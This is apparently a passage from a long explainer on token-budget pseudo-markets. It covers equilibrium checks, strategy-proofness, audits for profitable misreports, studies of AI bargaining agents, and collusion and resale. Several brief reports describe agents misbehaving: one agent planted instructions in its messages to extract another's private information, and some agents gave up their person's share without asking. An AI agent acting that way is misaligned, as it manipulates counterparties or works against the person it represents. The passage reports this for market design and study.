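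In the booking example, the prices were 30/19, 27/19 and 0, and Carla valued the items at 1, 0.1 and 0. Let α be 19/30 and μ be 0. Multiplying the prices by α gives 1, 0.9 and 0, which are at least as high as her values. So no lottery she could afford is worth more to her than 19/30, or about 0.633, which is what she got. To ensure efficiency, the operator should also check that nobody could have got the same value from a cheaper lottery.

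Bundles take more work because finding a person's best affordable schedule means solving a small integer program. Checking one set of prices for Wharton's 1,700 students takes only 1,700 of these programs, one per student, but the full search in 2014 involved solving 4.5 billion.

This kind of check also means the operator doesn't have to rely on worst-case guarantees. The operator can run any method, then measure how far each person's allocation falls short of the best one they could have bought. If the largest shortfall is 0.001, it doesn't matter that the method might have failed on some other market.

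### Choosing among several equilibria

A set of prices can pass every check and still favor someone. Suppose Ana values a processor at 4, a dataset at 2 and a block of memory at 1. Ben values the memory at 4, the dataset at 2 and the processor at 1. Nothing can be split, and each person has exactly 1 token. At least two sets of prices clear the market:

| Processor / dataset / memory | Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana / Ben |
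|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Processor and dataset | Memory | 6 / 4 |
| 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.3 | Processor | Memory and dataset | 4 / 6 |

Both outcomes are efficient and envy-free with no clearing error, so the operator can decide who gets the dataset by choosing which prices to use. If its staff prefer Ana, they could rerun the solver until it returns the first row, and Ben would find nothing wrong with the prices.

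Lottery markets can also have several separate equilibria, as Chen and colleagues show with an example that uses only the values 0, ½ and 1. They prove that it is NP-hard even to tell whether the highest total value among the equilibria reaches a given figure or falls about 0.6% short of it. (NP-hard problems are another large group with no known fast algorithms.) Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total would also require comparing one person's values with another's, which equal budgets were meant to avoid.

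A practical rule is to use the first acceptable result from a published procedure. The operator should fix the code, the permitted error and the stopping rule before it sees any reports. A random number can set the starting prices, but it should come from a source the operator doesn't control, such as a public lottery draw after reporting closes. An operator that picked the number itself could try several and keep the result it liked, and agents that knew the number before reporting closed could simulate the market and adjust their reports. An auditor with access to the reports can rerun the software and confirm that it gives the same allocation.

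## Testing whether misreporting pays

A designer also needs to know how much an agent could gain for its person by misreporting that person's preferences, because prices can be computed correctly from false reports.

### A lie that works in a small market

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 token to spend on two finely divisible goods, x and y, with one unit of each for sale. Ana values each good at 0.5, and Ben wants only x. If both agents are honest, each good costs 1 token. Ben buys x, and Ana gets y, worth 0.5 to her.

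Now suppose Ana's agent reports 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y. The market then clears only when x costs nine times as much as y, at prices of 1.8 and 0.2. Ben's token buys 5/9 of x. Ana buys all of y for 0.2 tokens and spends the other 0.8 on the remaining 4/9 of x. Her bundle is worth 0.72 by her true values, a gain of 44%. More extreme lies bring her close to 0.75.

The lie works because Ana is the only buyer of y, so pretending not to care about it makes it cheap. With 50 people of each type and 50 units of each good, if one person like Ana tells the same lie, the other 49 still want y. Its price falls only to 0.98, and the price of x rises to 1.02. The solver spends the liar's whole token on x, and she gets 0.98 units, worth 0.49, which is less than she would have gotten by being honest.

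She can still gain from a very small lie. If she reports 0.5025 and 0.4975, she gets 0.5013, a gain of a quarter of one percent. But if she reports 0.51 and 0.49, she gets 0.49 again. To gain this way, her agent would need to know almost exactly what everyone else was reporting, and the gain would hardly be worth the effort.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) turns this observation into a definition. The definition assumes that the other participants' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible set of preferences a probability above zero. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* (SP-L) if, for any such distribution and any small amount ε, no lie raises a person's expected value by more than ε once the market is large enough.

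SP-L is weaker than strategy-proofness because it allows small gains and averages over what others might report instead of covering every case. The averaging matters even in huge markets. Suppose an auction sells two identical items per bidder at a single price, and one bidder knows that everyone else will ask for exactly two at $100 each. Even with a million bidders, if she asks for one instead of two, demand falls just below supply and the price drops from $100 to zero. SP-L does not cover such cases because people rarely know so much about each other. An operator can limit what they know by keeping reports secret until reporting closes. But if thousands of people use the same AI assistant, their reports may not be independent, and the company that runs it may see all their reports.

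Envy-freeness implies SP-L. Suppose Ana reports some other person's preferences instead of her own. Her total gain is what she gains by switching to that person's allocation at unchanged prices, plus what she gains because her report changes the prices. In an envy-free mechanism, the first part can't be positive, because she doesn't prefer anyone else's allocation to her own. The second part vanishes as the market grows, because one report among many is unlikely to change the prices much. In the two-person example, someone who really valued the goods at 0.9 and 0.1 would have bought x at the honest prices, and x is worth 0.5 to Ana. Her entire gain of 0.22 therefore came from changing the prices.

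Azevedo and Budish also show how quickly the limit on the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of people, *n*, grows. For envy-free mechanisms such as Hylland and Zeckhauser's, it shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. A-CEEI guarantees only that nobody envies a person who drew a smaller random budget, and the proof for it gives a slower rate of roughly 1/*n*<sup>1/4</sup>. Cutting the limit to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many people in the first kind of market and 10,000 times as many in the second.

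The definition separates mechanisms that have worked from those that haven't. The points auction and Harvard's draft are not SP-L, so even a student who can't affect prices can gain by lying, and researchers have documented students doing so in both. Similarly, bidders in government bond auctions considerably understate what they would pay when each winner pays their own bid, but hardly at all when all winners pay the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders. Azevedo and Budish report that Wharton's training manual for Course Match used the same reasoning: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

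### How much a lie can gain in a small market

In markets that aren't large, researchers measure the danger of misreporting with an *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which one person can multiply the value of their allocation by lying while everyone else's reports stay the same. In the example with Ana and Ben, Ana's ratio is 1.5.

For finely divisible goods, Chen, Deng and colleagues, in *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets*, prove that the ratio is below 2 if people's values for different goods add up, and at most about 1.445 if each person spends fixed fractions of their budget on each good. Neither limit can be lowered. Chen, Deng and Zhang prove that the ratio is also below 2 for people who need goods in fixed proportions, such as two blocks of memory per processor.

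A lemma in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) helps explain the limit of 2 for additive values. Suppose there is one unit of each good. When Ana joins the market, no price falls, and the prices together rise by exactly her budget. By changing her report, she can therefore lower the prices of some goods by at most her budget in total. Since her budget is 1 token, any bundle she gets by lying would have cost at most 2 tokens at the honest prices, so it is worth at most twice the best bundle she could have bought honestly. In the example, her 4/9 of x and all of y would have cost 1.44 tokens at the honest prices.

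The same paper covers the case where everyone misreports to get the most they can. When nobody can gain by changing their report, the geometric mean of people's values is at least half the best possible.

These limits don't improve as the market grows, because a large market can contain a small one. Among 10,000 people, Ana and Ben may be the only two who want a particular dataset. There may be no limit if people trade goods they brought themselves instead of spending tokens, according to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016). One reason is that such a market can have several equilibria, and a person may reach a good one instead of a bad one by lying.

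How much people can gain by misreporting also depends on the rule. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) studies how a group can divide a shared budget among projects. The rule that maximizes the product of people's utilities has an incentive ratio of 2. For three other rules, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters or projects.

A limit of a factor of 2 is better than no limit, but it would still let a liar do as well as an honest person with twice the budget. The limit also applies only to one person lying alone. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) considers groups. An operator who wants to know how much people could gain by lying in its own market has to measure it.

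### Searching for lies in real course data

Measurement is even more important for bundles of whole items, where the theory guarantees almost nothing at realistic sizes. The guarantee for SP-L mechanisms takes effect only when there are many more people than possible sets of preferences. With ten courses and schedules of five, there are 252 possible schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has about 500 digits.

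Budish and colleagues therefore used their faster A-CEEI solver, published in 2023, to search directly for misreports that would benefit a student. They treated the reports of real students at three business schools as truthful. For each student, a program tried raising or lowering the score of one course at a time, by factors from 2 to 16,000. It kept the change that helped most and repeated this until no single change helped.

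Each step of the search used only five runs of the market, so many of the apparent gains were luck. The researchers ran every promising lie up to 100 more times, discarded those without a statistically significant gain, and tested the rest on another 100 runs. They also ran the search on Harvard's draft, which students are known to manipulate, to check that it could find profitable lies where they exist.

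The table shows how many students could gain by misreporting and, in parentheses, their average gain. The program had access to everyone else's reports but not to the random budgets.

| School | A-CEEI, no envy rule | A-CEEI, ordinary envy rule | A-CEEI, contested-envy rule | Harvard's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school, about 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League school, about 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
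| Third school, about 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

The three versions of A-CEEI differ in how freely the solver may adjust people's random budgets in response to the reports. The first allows any tiny change. Under the ordinary envy rule, the solver may not leave Ana envying Ben if she originally drew the larger budget.

At the Ivy League school, the search found a simple lie that beats the ordinary rule. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat in a popular course. Ana also wants research credits with her adviser, which are free and unlimited, and she values them more than the popular course. Ben's second choice is a cheap course that is already full. If he misses the popular course, he will overfill the cheap one. The solver can avoid this by giving him the last seat, even if Ana drew the larger budget. The envy rule doesn't prevent it, because Ana prefers her research credits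 to Ben's course.

Ana does better if she ranks the research credits below the popular course. According to that ranking, she would envy Ben, so the solver can't push her budget below his if hers started larger. She still gets the research credits because they are free. The lie never hurts her, and she only needs to know that the credits never run out. Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for more than a year without predicting this manipulation.

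Their solution is to ignore free items when judging envy. Ana has *contested envy* if she would prefer some combination of Ben's items and free items to her own bundle. She prefers the popular course plus the research credits to the credits alone, so she now gets the same protection whether or not she lies. At the Ivy League school, this reduced the number of students who could gain by lying from 15 to one, whose gain was negligible.

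The results were similar when the program didn't know the other students' reports and had to plan for a random selection of similar students. At the Ivy League school, 11 students could gain an average of 4.7% under the ordinary rule, but none could gain under the contested-envy rule.

Lying can still help under the new rule. Suppose Ana wants only the last seat in the popular course but claims a cheap, full course is her second choice. Giving her the popular course then keeps the cheap one from overflowing. The lie can backfire if the cheap course turns out to have room. Budish and colleagues suspect that similar lies also work when budgets are purely random, since asking for the cheap course raises its price and leaves rivals with less to spend on the popular one.

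The experiment is good evidence that the contested-envy rule helps, but weaker evidence that A-CEEI is safe. The search covered only three schools, and it changed only scores, so it could have missed lies about which courses go together. Nobody knows why one school was so much more vulnerable than the others, although two of its courses cost more than some students' whole budgets. Budish and colleagues also mention an earlier test of team formation by Wright and Vorobeychik, in which 17 students ranked each other and a version of A-CEEI was easier to manipulate than a draft.

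An AI agent with a fast solver and last semester's reports could run the same kind of search for the person it represents. The usual defense that the market is too complicated for a student to game is therefore much weaker when agents write the reports.

### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

SP-L limits what each person can gain by misreporting but doesn't guarantee that anyone's best report is exactly honest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if even a small fraction of people misreport, the outcome could be far from the predicted one. They propose *uniform strategy-proofness*, which requires that, with probability approaching 1 as the market grows, honest reporting is best for everyone at once, whatever the others report.

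Their mechanism adds a rounding step to competitive equilibrium from random incomes. The operator counts how many people submitted each possible report, then rounds every count up to the next mark on a scale with a random starting point. The solver computes prices from the rounded counts. If Ana lies, two of the original counts change by one, which usually leaves the rounded counts and the prices unchanged. In that case, her lie only makes the solver buy her a worse bundle. With 10,000 people, the proof implies at most a 3% chance that anyone could change the rounded counts.

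This protection wastes goods, because rounding up adds imaginary people. The marks are τ√*n* apart, where τ is the number of possible reports. With 10,000 people and two possible reports, the marks are 200 apart and rounding adds about 200 imaginary people, or 2%. With ten possible reports, it adds about 5,000, and roughly a third of the scarce goods could go unsold. Real markets for bundles allow far more than ten possible reports. The mechanism can also exceed the supply of an item slightly, as the version without rounding can, by at most four copies if no one takes more than five items.

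The paper by Echenique and colleagues on dormitory rooms and other combined plans offers a mechanism that never allocates more than the supply. The operator first forecasts the mix of preferences and the resources per person, and finds an envy-free and efficient allocation for that forecast. The operator then gives each type of person a weight, chosen so that this allocation maximizes the weighted sum of everyone's values. When the real reports arrive, the solver maximizes the same weighted sum over the feasible allocations, and breaks ties by choosing the one closest to the forecast allocation.

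The allocation is always efficient for the reported preferences. In a large market whose reports resemble the forecast, envy and the gains from lying are both small. This holds for the actual reports, not just on average as in SP-L. But if the forecast is badly wrong, the guarantees against envy and lying disappear, so the method is better suited to a university whose students want much the same things every year than to a new market for AI agents.

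For mechanisms that people can manipulate, Azevedo and Budish also suggest having software do the manipulating for everyone. People report their preferences honestly, and the software works out the mix of preferences and plays each person's best strategy against it. If the equilibrium strategies change smoothly with the mix, the combined mechanism is SP-L and gives about the same results as the original in a large market. People then don't lose out by having an agent that is worse at strategy, though agents may still differ in other ways.

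Removing all reward for lying requires larger sacrifices. A mechanism is *unanimous* if everyone gets their favorite item whenever all the favorites are different. Basteck and Ehlers, in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Random Assignment*, prove that no mechanism for assigning one item to each person can be unanimous, strategy-proof and envy-free. Even if 100 people all have different favorites, a strategy-proof and envy-free mechanism that meets a weak condition against waste can guarantee each person no more than a 2% chance of getting their favorite. Random serial dictatorship is unanimous and strategy-proof, but not envy-free.

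The problem is easier in computing clusters, because many tasks need resources in fixed proportions. *Dominant resource fairness*, which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, gives everyone the same share of whichever resource they use most heavily. Suppose a cluster has 60 processors and 60 blocks of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs two processors and one block, and each of Ben's needs one processor and four blocks. The table compares this rule with an equal-budget market.

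| | Ana's tasks | Ben's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets, both honest | 25.7 | 8.6 |
| Equal budgets, Ben claims to need two processors per task | 20 | 10 |
| Dominant resource fairness, both honest | 20 | 10 |
| Dominant resource fairness, Ben tells the same lie | 20 | 10 |

Under dominant resource fairness, Ana gets two thirds of the processors and Ben gets two thirds of the memory. Ben cannot run more tasks by lying. He would need more of both resources, which would raise his largest share. The rule would then raise Ana's largest share by the same amount, and both would use more memory, which is impossible because the memory has already run out.

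The rule is also efficient and envy-free for such tasks. Its guarantee no longer holds when people can substitute one resource for another, as Ana does with hours and priority slots.

*Partial allocation*, which Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed in 2013, handles additive values by discarding some of the goods. The solver first finds the equal-budget allocation, then gives each person only a fraction of their bundle. The more a person's presence reduces the product of everyone else's values, the smaller their fraction.

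In the example at the start of this section, Ana's honest purchase of y doesn't reduce Ben's value, so she keeps all of it. Ben's purchase of x reduces Ana's value from 1 to 0.5, so he keeps only half of x, and the other half goes to waste. If Ana tells her lie, Ben's value falls from 1 to 5/9, so she keeps only 5/9 of her larger bundle. That is worth 0.40 to her, compared with 0.50 if she is honest. Everyone is sure to keep at least 1/*e* of their bundle, or about 37%. Still, this is a lot of waste to accept for honesty in a market where the best available lie might gain a quarter of one percent.

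Even full strategy-proofness doesn't ensure honest reports. Some new doctors in the United States misreport their preferences to the system that matches them with hospitals, although lying can't help them. An operator may get more accurate reports from a nearly strategy-proof market that it explains well than from a fully strategy-proof one that wastes resources and that people don't understand.

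### An audit before launch

For most pseudo-markets, a sensible course is to choose a mechanism that is SP-L and then attack it before people depend on it. The operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Test the whole system.** The search should include the repair stages and the fallback for when the solver fails. Course Match's last stage, which gave students extra tokens to spend on empty seats, had no proven protection against lying even though A-CEEI did.
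2. **Use several realistic markets.** These should include small markets, and markets where one item costs more than some people's budgets. If there are no past reports, the operator can survey people or simulate them.
3. **Vary what the liar knows.** One search should assume that the agent knows everyone else's reports, and another that it knows only past prices. A lie that works in the second search is more dangerous because anyone could use it.
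4. **Search with more than one method.** Changing one score at a time is a good start. The operator should also give capable AI agents a copy of the solver and reward them for finding lies, since participants' agents could do the same. Running each method on a mechanism with known weaknesses shows whether it can find anything.
5. **Retest every lie on new runs.** Out of 1,000 worthless lies, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance. A second test on new runs reduces this to two or three.
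6. **Decide in advance what is acceptable.** The operator should set limits on the gain, on the number of people who could achieve it and on the harm to others. A 1% gain that never backfires may be worse than a 5% gain that requires perfect information, because more agents will try it.
7. **Fix the rule and search again.** A fix can create a new opening. Ana's lie about her research credits worked because of a rule that was meant to prevent lying.

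If a search for profitable lies among 500 randomly chosen participants finds none, up to about 0.6% of all participants could still have one that the same search would detect, and a better search might find more. The operator should therefore repeat the audit after launch and whenever much more capable agents become available. The reports may already contain lies by then, but the direct choices used to test agents' accuracy can help expose them.

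## Measuring the advantage of a more capable agent

Even if no agent can ever gain by lying, a better agent can get more for the same tokens. In the first market for hours and slots, each cost 1 token, and Ana valued an hour twice as much as a slot. If a weak agent swaps her two values and spends her 100 tokens on slots, she gets 100 slots, which are worth only as much to her as the 50 hours a good agent could have bought with 50 tokens. More participants wouldn't help her, because the agent's mistake doesn't depend on her effect on prices.

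### How a better agent helps

A more capable agent may be better at finding profitable lies, understanding its person, predicting prices, haggling, or using the resource once it has won it. Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) limits only the gain from lies, and only in large markets. Central reporting removes some of the other advantages:

| Advantage | Central reporting | Live or repeated bidding |
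|---|---|---|
| Finding profitable lies | Small in a large SP-L market | Depends on the bidding rules |
| Understanding the person | Remains | Remains |
| Predicting prices | Gone, unless people can save tokens | Remains |
| Haggling | Gone | Remains if agents can make each other offers |
| Using the resource well | Remains | Remains |

If people can save tokens, forecasting helps even when a solver sets the prices. Suppose a slot costs 6 tokens today and 3 tomorrow, and Ben has 6 tokens and two tasks that can wait. An agent that expects the price to fall waits and buys him two slots, while an agent that doesn't expect this buys only one today. Today's solver can't correct this difference because tomorrow's market hasn't opened.

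An operator could remove the advantage of using computing hours more efficiently by selling finished tasks instead and having the same software do everyone's work. But this would suit only standard tasks, and people who wanted computing for something unusual would lose out.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) treats the number of agents a person can run as an advantage separate from the agents' quality. Even if 50 agents shared one budget, Ana could have them test different reports on a copy of the solver, or work on different parts of a task at the same time.

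### Project Deal

The best evidence from real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language, and nobody could step in once trading began.

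Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
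|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the price effects are around 12% to 13%. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but much of this difference probably comes from the buyers purchasing different things. When identical items are compared, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45.

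People didn't seem to notice the difference, rating deals by Opus and Haiku as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That is too few people to show that the models satisfied them equally, since the result is compatible with anything from about 40% to almost 80% of people preferring the Opus result.

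Project Deal shows that equal budgets don't make agents equal when the agents haggle, but it doesn't test a pseudo-market. The $100 was real money, which people received afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Prices came from separate negotiations, so two people could pay different amounts for the same thing. If a solver had set one price for the bike, a Haiku buyer and an Opus buyer would have paid the same. The experiment also had no market with only Haiku agents, so it can't show whether weak agents do badly in general or mainly against strong ones.

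A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), removed money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. Given two books, an agent ranked them in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their people, not because they traded badly. When it reran the trading with different models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

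According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their person ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That was kind to the group, but Ben might not want an agent that gives up some of his share for other people without asking him.

### Other studies of bargaining agents

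Older models differed much more. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products such as cars and electronics in simulated negotiations. The best seller, GPT-4.1, made 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer facing a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller facing a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. Some buyers also spent more than they had, which a token market can prevent by rejecting any bid larger than the bidder's balance.

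Newer models' results also depend on whether they buy or sell. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 models captured more of the gains from trade as sellers than as buyers. A test in which the stronger agents did most of the selling would exaggerate their advantage.

More capable models don't always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

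How the profit was split depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable the model was. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model was the worst seller against other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the profit. Among models from the same company, the more capable model tended to get a larger share.

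Instructions mattered far more here than in Project Deal. How patient each agent was told to be explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment produced. The two results are compatible because the instructions were very different. Anthropic's employees asked for a style, such as friendly or aggressive, whereas Liang and Xu told both agents exactly how much each would lose by waiting. An agent that knows its opponent is in a hurry has a good reason to hold out.

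People who have time to advise their agents may also gain an advantage. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations between recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both sides always used the same model, but in some runs one agent could consult a simulated user. This raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average, and consulting the user only at the start raised it by 7.0%. The agents without a user already had a full description of what their person wanted, so the gain can't simply come from learning facts they lacked. Agents with a user opened with more aggressive offers.

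The gain was 36% when the two sides haggled over the price of one item, but close to zero in two games where they divided several kinds of goods that each side valued differently. Dividing goods like this is much more like a pseudo-market. Consulting a user helped Claude Sonnet 5 by only 1.7%, which could be chance, compared with 19.0% for the older Haiku 4.5. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a 13% advantage in haggling would carry over to a market for bundles.

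Another reason for caution is that an agent that bargains well one-on-one may do worse when it has competitors. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers competed for shippers. A program that had learned to bargain only in isolated negotiations found a match 62% of the time when the market was balanced, but only 16% when shippers were scarce and other carriers were competing for them.

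Results with current models are still coming in. In December 2026, Yale announced an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, but the announcement didn't name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

### Remedies

Replacing live bidding with central reporting removes the most advantages at once, including speed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that agents in a simulated market of customers and businesses strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. Central reporting also keeps agents from manipulating each other. 凤凰网 describes a negotiation in which one agent planted instructions in its messages to make the other reveal private information.

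If wants change too fast for central reporting, the operator can collect bids for a minute or an hour and treat them all as simultaneous. Stock markets have used such *batch auctions* to counter traders who compete on speed. Prices then take longer to reflect new information, a drawback that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) discusses. Batching removes the reward for being a millisecond faster, but agents that forecast prices better still have an advantage.

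The operator could require everyone to use the same agent. This would equalize bargaining skill, but not how well the agent understands each person. Someone with a better private agent could have it write their instructions to the common one, which would restore some of the advantage. If the common agent overlooks an unusual need, everyone with that need loses at once and has no other agent to turn to.

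**A public option.** An agent that people can use at no charge, but don't have to use, avoids that problem. Sharp and colleagues ask whether governments should provide one or subsidize private services, and how good it must be to give people real power. They warn that a single government-backed provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Liang and Xu's results suggest that a mid-range model would be enough to prevent most disastrous deals, but not to secure an equal share against the best models. A public option is therefore more useful alongside central reporting, where it doesn't have to outbargain other agents, than in a market where agents negotiate with each other.

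An operator could cap the computing power used for each bid, but it can't see what an agent worked out before submitting. Limiting how many reports or bids each person can submit is easier to enforce. More computing power also doesn't always produce better results. In the freight market, language models with up to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two best specialized bargaining programs and won none. One reasoning model found a match only 2.5% of the time because it often missed the 90-second deadline on the researchers' computer, so a short deadline may just reward people with faster hardware.

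**Matching similar agents.** *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. This could help in bargaining, but it would work badly in a pseudo-market. If Ana and Ben traded in separate markets, they would face different prices, and equal budgets would no longer ensure that each could afford the other's bundle. Agents can also gain more by lying in smaller markets.

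**Audits by agent type.** People may not notice that their agent is bad, so the operator should compare agents' results. For each person, it should measure the shortfall from the best bundle they could have bought, judged by their direct choices. Comparing users' happiness isn't enough, because someone with unusual tastes can do well with a poor agent. The audit should separate agents by capability, developer and the instructions people give them.

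### An experiment that would separate the advantages

A decisive experiment would give everyone the same token budget, randomly assign strong and weak agents, and run the same market under different rules. In some runs, the researchers would assign each person a cash value for every bundle and tell the agent those exact values, so it would have nothing to learn about its person. In other runs, people would choose among goods they actually wanted, and the agent would have to interview them to learn their preferences.

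| Rules | What an advantage would show if agents know the values | What interviews add |
|---|---|---|
| Central reporting, no saving | Finding profitable lies | Understanding the person |
| Repeated sealed bids | Predicting prices and choosing bids | Understanding the person |
| Haggling with tokens | Bargaining and finding partners | Understanding the person |

At first, the same standard software should carry out everyone's tasks. In later runs, the agents should do the work themselves, which would show how much they differ in using what they win. The researchers should also vary the proportion of strong agents from none to all to test whether Ben's weak agent does worse because Ana's is strong.

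Tokens are the most useful unit for the results. Under central reporting, the researchers can calculate what Ben's weak agent would have bought with 110 tokens, 120 tokens and so on, and ask him to compare each bundle with the one a strong agent got him for 100. If he likes the 120-token bundle exactly as much as the strong agent's, the better agent was worth 20 tokens to him, and the operator can judge that gap as it would any other difference in budgets.

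If 60% of people truly preferred the strong agent's bundle, the experiment would need about 200 people to compare both agents' bundles to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% level.

None of the studies described here ran this experiment. Project Deal had the random assignment but no token prices, and the Wharton experiment had token prices but no AI agents. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Sharp and colleagues still say researchers need to measure performance gaps between stronger and weaker agents in controlled interactions. An operator could run much of the experiment before launch, because it can compute several parallel markets for the same people and carry out only one, as Project Deal did.

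## Limiting collusion, side payments and resale

Even if everyone has an equal budget and an equally good agent, people can change who gets what by pooling their tokens, selling them for cash or reselling what they win.

Participants can collude without money by pooling their tokens. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have 100 tokens each, and the highest bidder gets a machine for a month. If all three bid everything, the operator draws lots and each has a one-in-three chance. If Ana and Ben instead combine their tokens, bid 200 and toss a coin, each has a one-in-two chance and Carla has none. A lottery market removes this advantage, because 200 of the 300 tokens buy a two-thirds chance, and Ana and Ben still get one third each.

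### What happens when tokens sell for cash

Suppose the operator runs the lottery market, and the month on the machine is worth $900 to Ana, $300 to Ben and $150 to Carla. Their one-third chances are worth $300, $100 and $50. Ana offers the other two $150 each for their tokens. Both accept, so she gets the machine for certain.

| | Everyone keeps their tokens | Ana buys the others' tokens | The operator sells the machine for $450 and shares the money equally |
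|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's gain | $300 | $600 | $600 |
| Ben's gain | $100 | $150 | $150 |
| Carla's gain | $50 | $150 | $150 |

The last two columns are the same. Ana has turned the pseudo-market into a sale for money, plus a cash payment to the people who gave up their chances. Banning the sale of tokens wouldn't prevent this if Ben could win the machine and then sell it to her.

### The case for allowing resale

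All three people think the deal makes them better off, and Ben and Carla can spend the cash on anything. Che, Gale and Kim (2012) also argue, in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, that a lottery gives some of the items to poor people who couldn't afford them in an ordinary market. If resale is allowed, winners who value the item highly keep it and the others sell.

The table applies their formulas to a market with one item for every four people. Each person's value for an item and the most they can pay are both spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and are unrelated to each other.

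| Method | Average value of an item to the person who ends up with it |
|---|---|
| Free lottery without resale | $500 |
| Sale at the market price | $750 |
| Free lottery with resale | $783 |
| Items go to whoever values them most | $875 |

Che and colleagues prove that the first three methods rank in the same order for other distributions. But unlike a free lottery, a pseudo-market for several goods already lets people give up what they want less for what they want more. Resale would therefore probably add less to a pseudo-market than it does in the table.

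### The case against

Allowing resale attracts people who don't want the item themselves. Che and Gale (2006), in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership*, call resale critical to the lottery's benefit but warn that speculation undermines that benefit. If as many speculators as genuine participants entered the lottery in the table, the $783 would fall to $766. As more joined, it would approach the ordinary market's $750. Identity checks can keep outsiders away, but not members who ask for the item only to sell it.

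Che and colleagues suggest taxing resale heavily enough to make speculation unprofitable, and using the revenue to pay people who don't want the item for staying out. An operator could also forbid resale before a certain date.

Resale also makes prices a worse guide to what people need. Once tokens sell for $1 each, spending one means giving up $1. If Ben is $60 short on his rent, he has a reason to sell 60 tokens no matter how useful the computing time would be to him. A creditor or an employer could also press him to hand over tokens, but they would have no reason to if he couldn't transfer them.

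### Which goods suit resale

Governments differ on whether people may transfer what they are allocated. According to Che and colleagues, South Korea caps the price of new housing, allocates it by lottery when too many people apply, and lets the winners resell. Many countries charge a nominal fee for fishing rights that holders can transfer. Governments often allocate immigration visas by lottery too, but holders can't sell them. Many countries used to allocate radio spectrum by lottery and allow resale, but later switched to auctions. During the US Civil War, men drafted into the Union Army could pay others to serve in their place. Those payments were voluntary, but they shifted the danger to people who needed the money.

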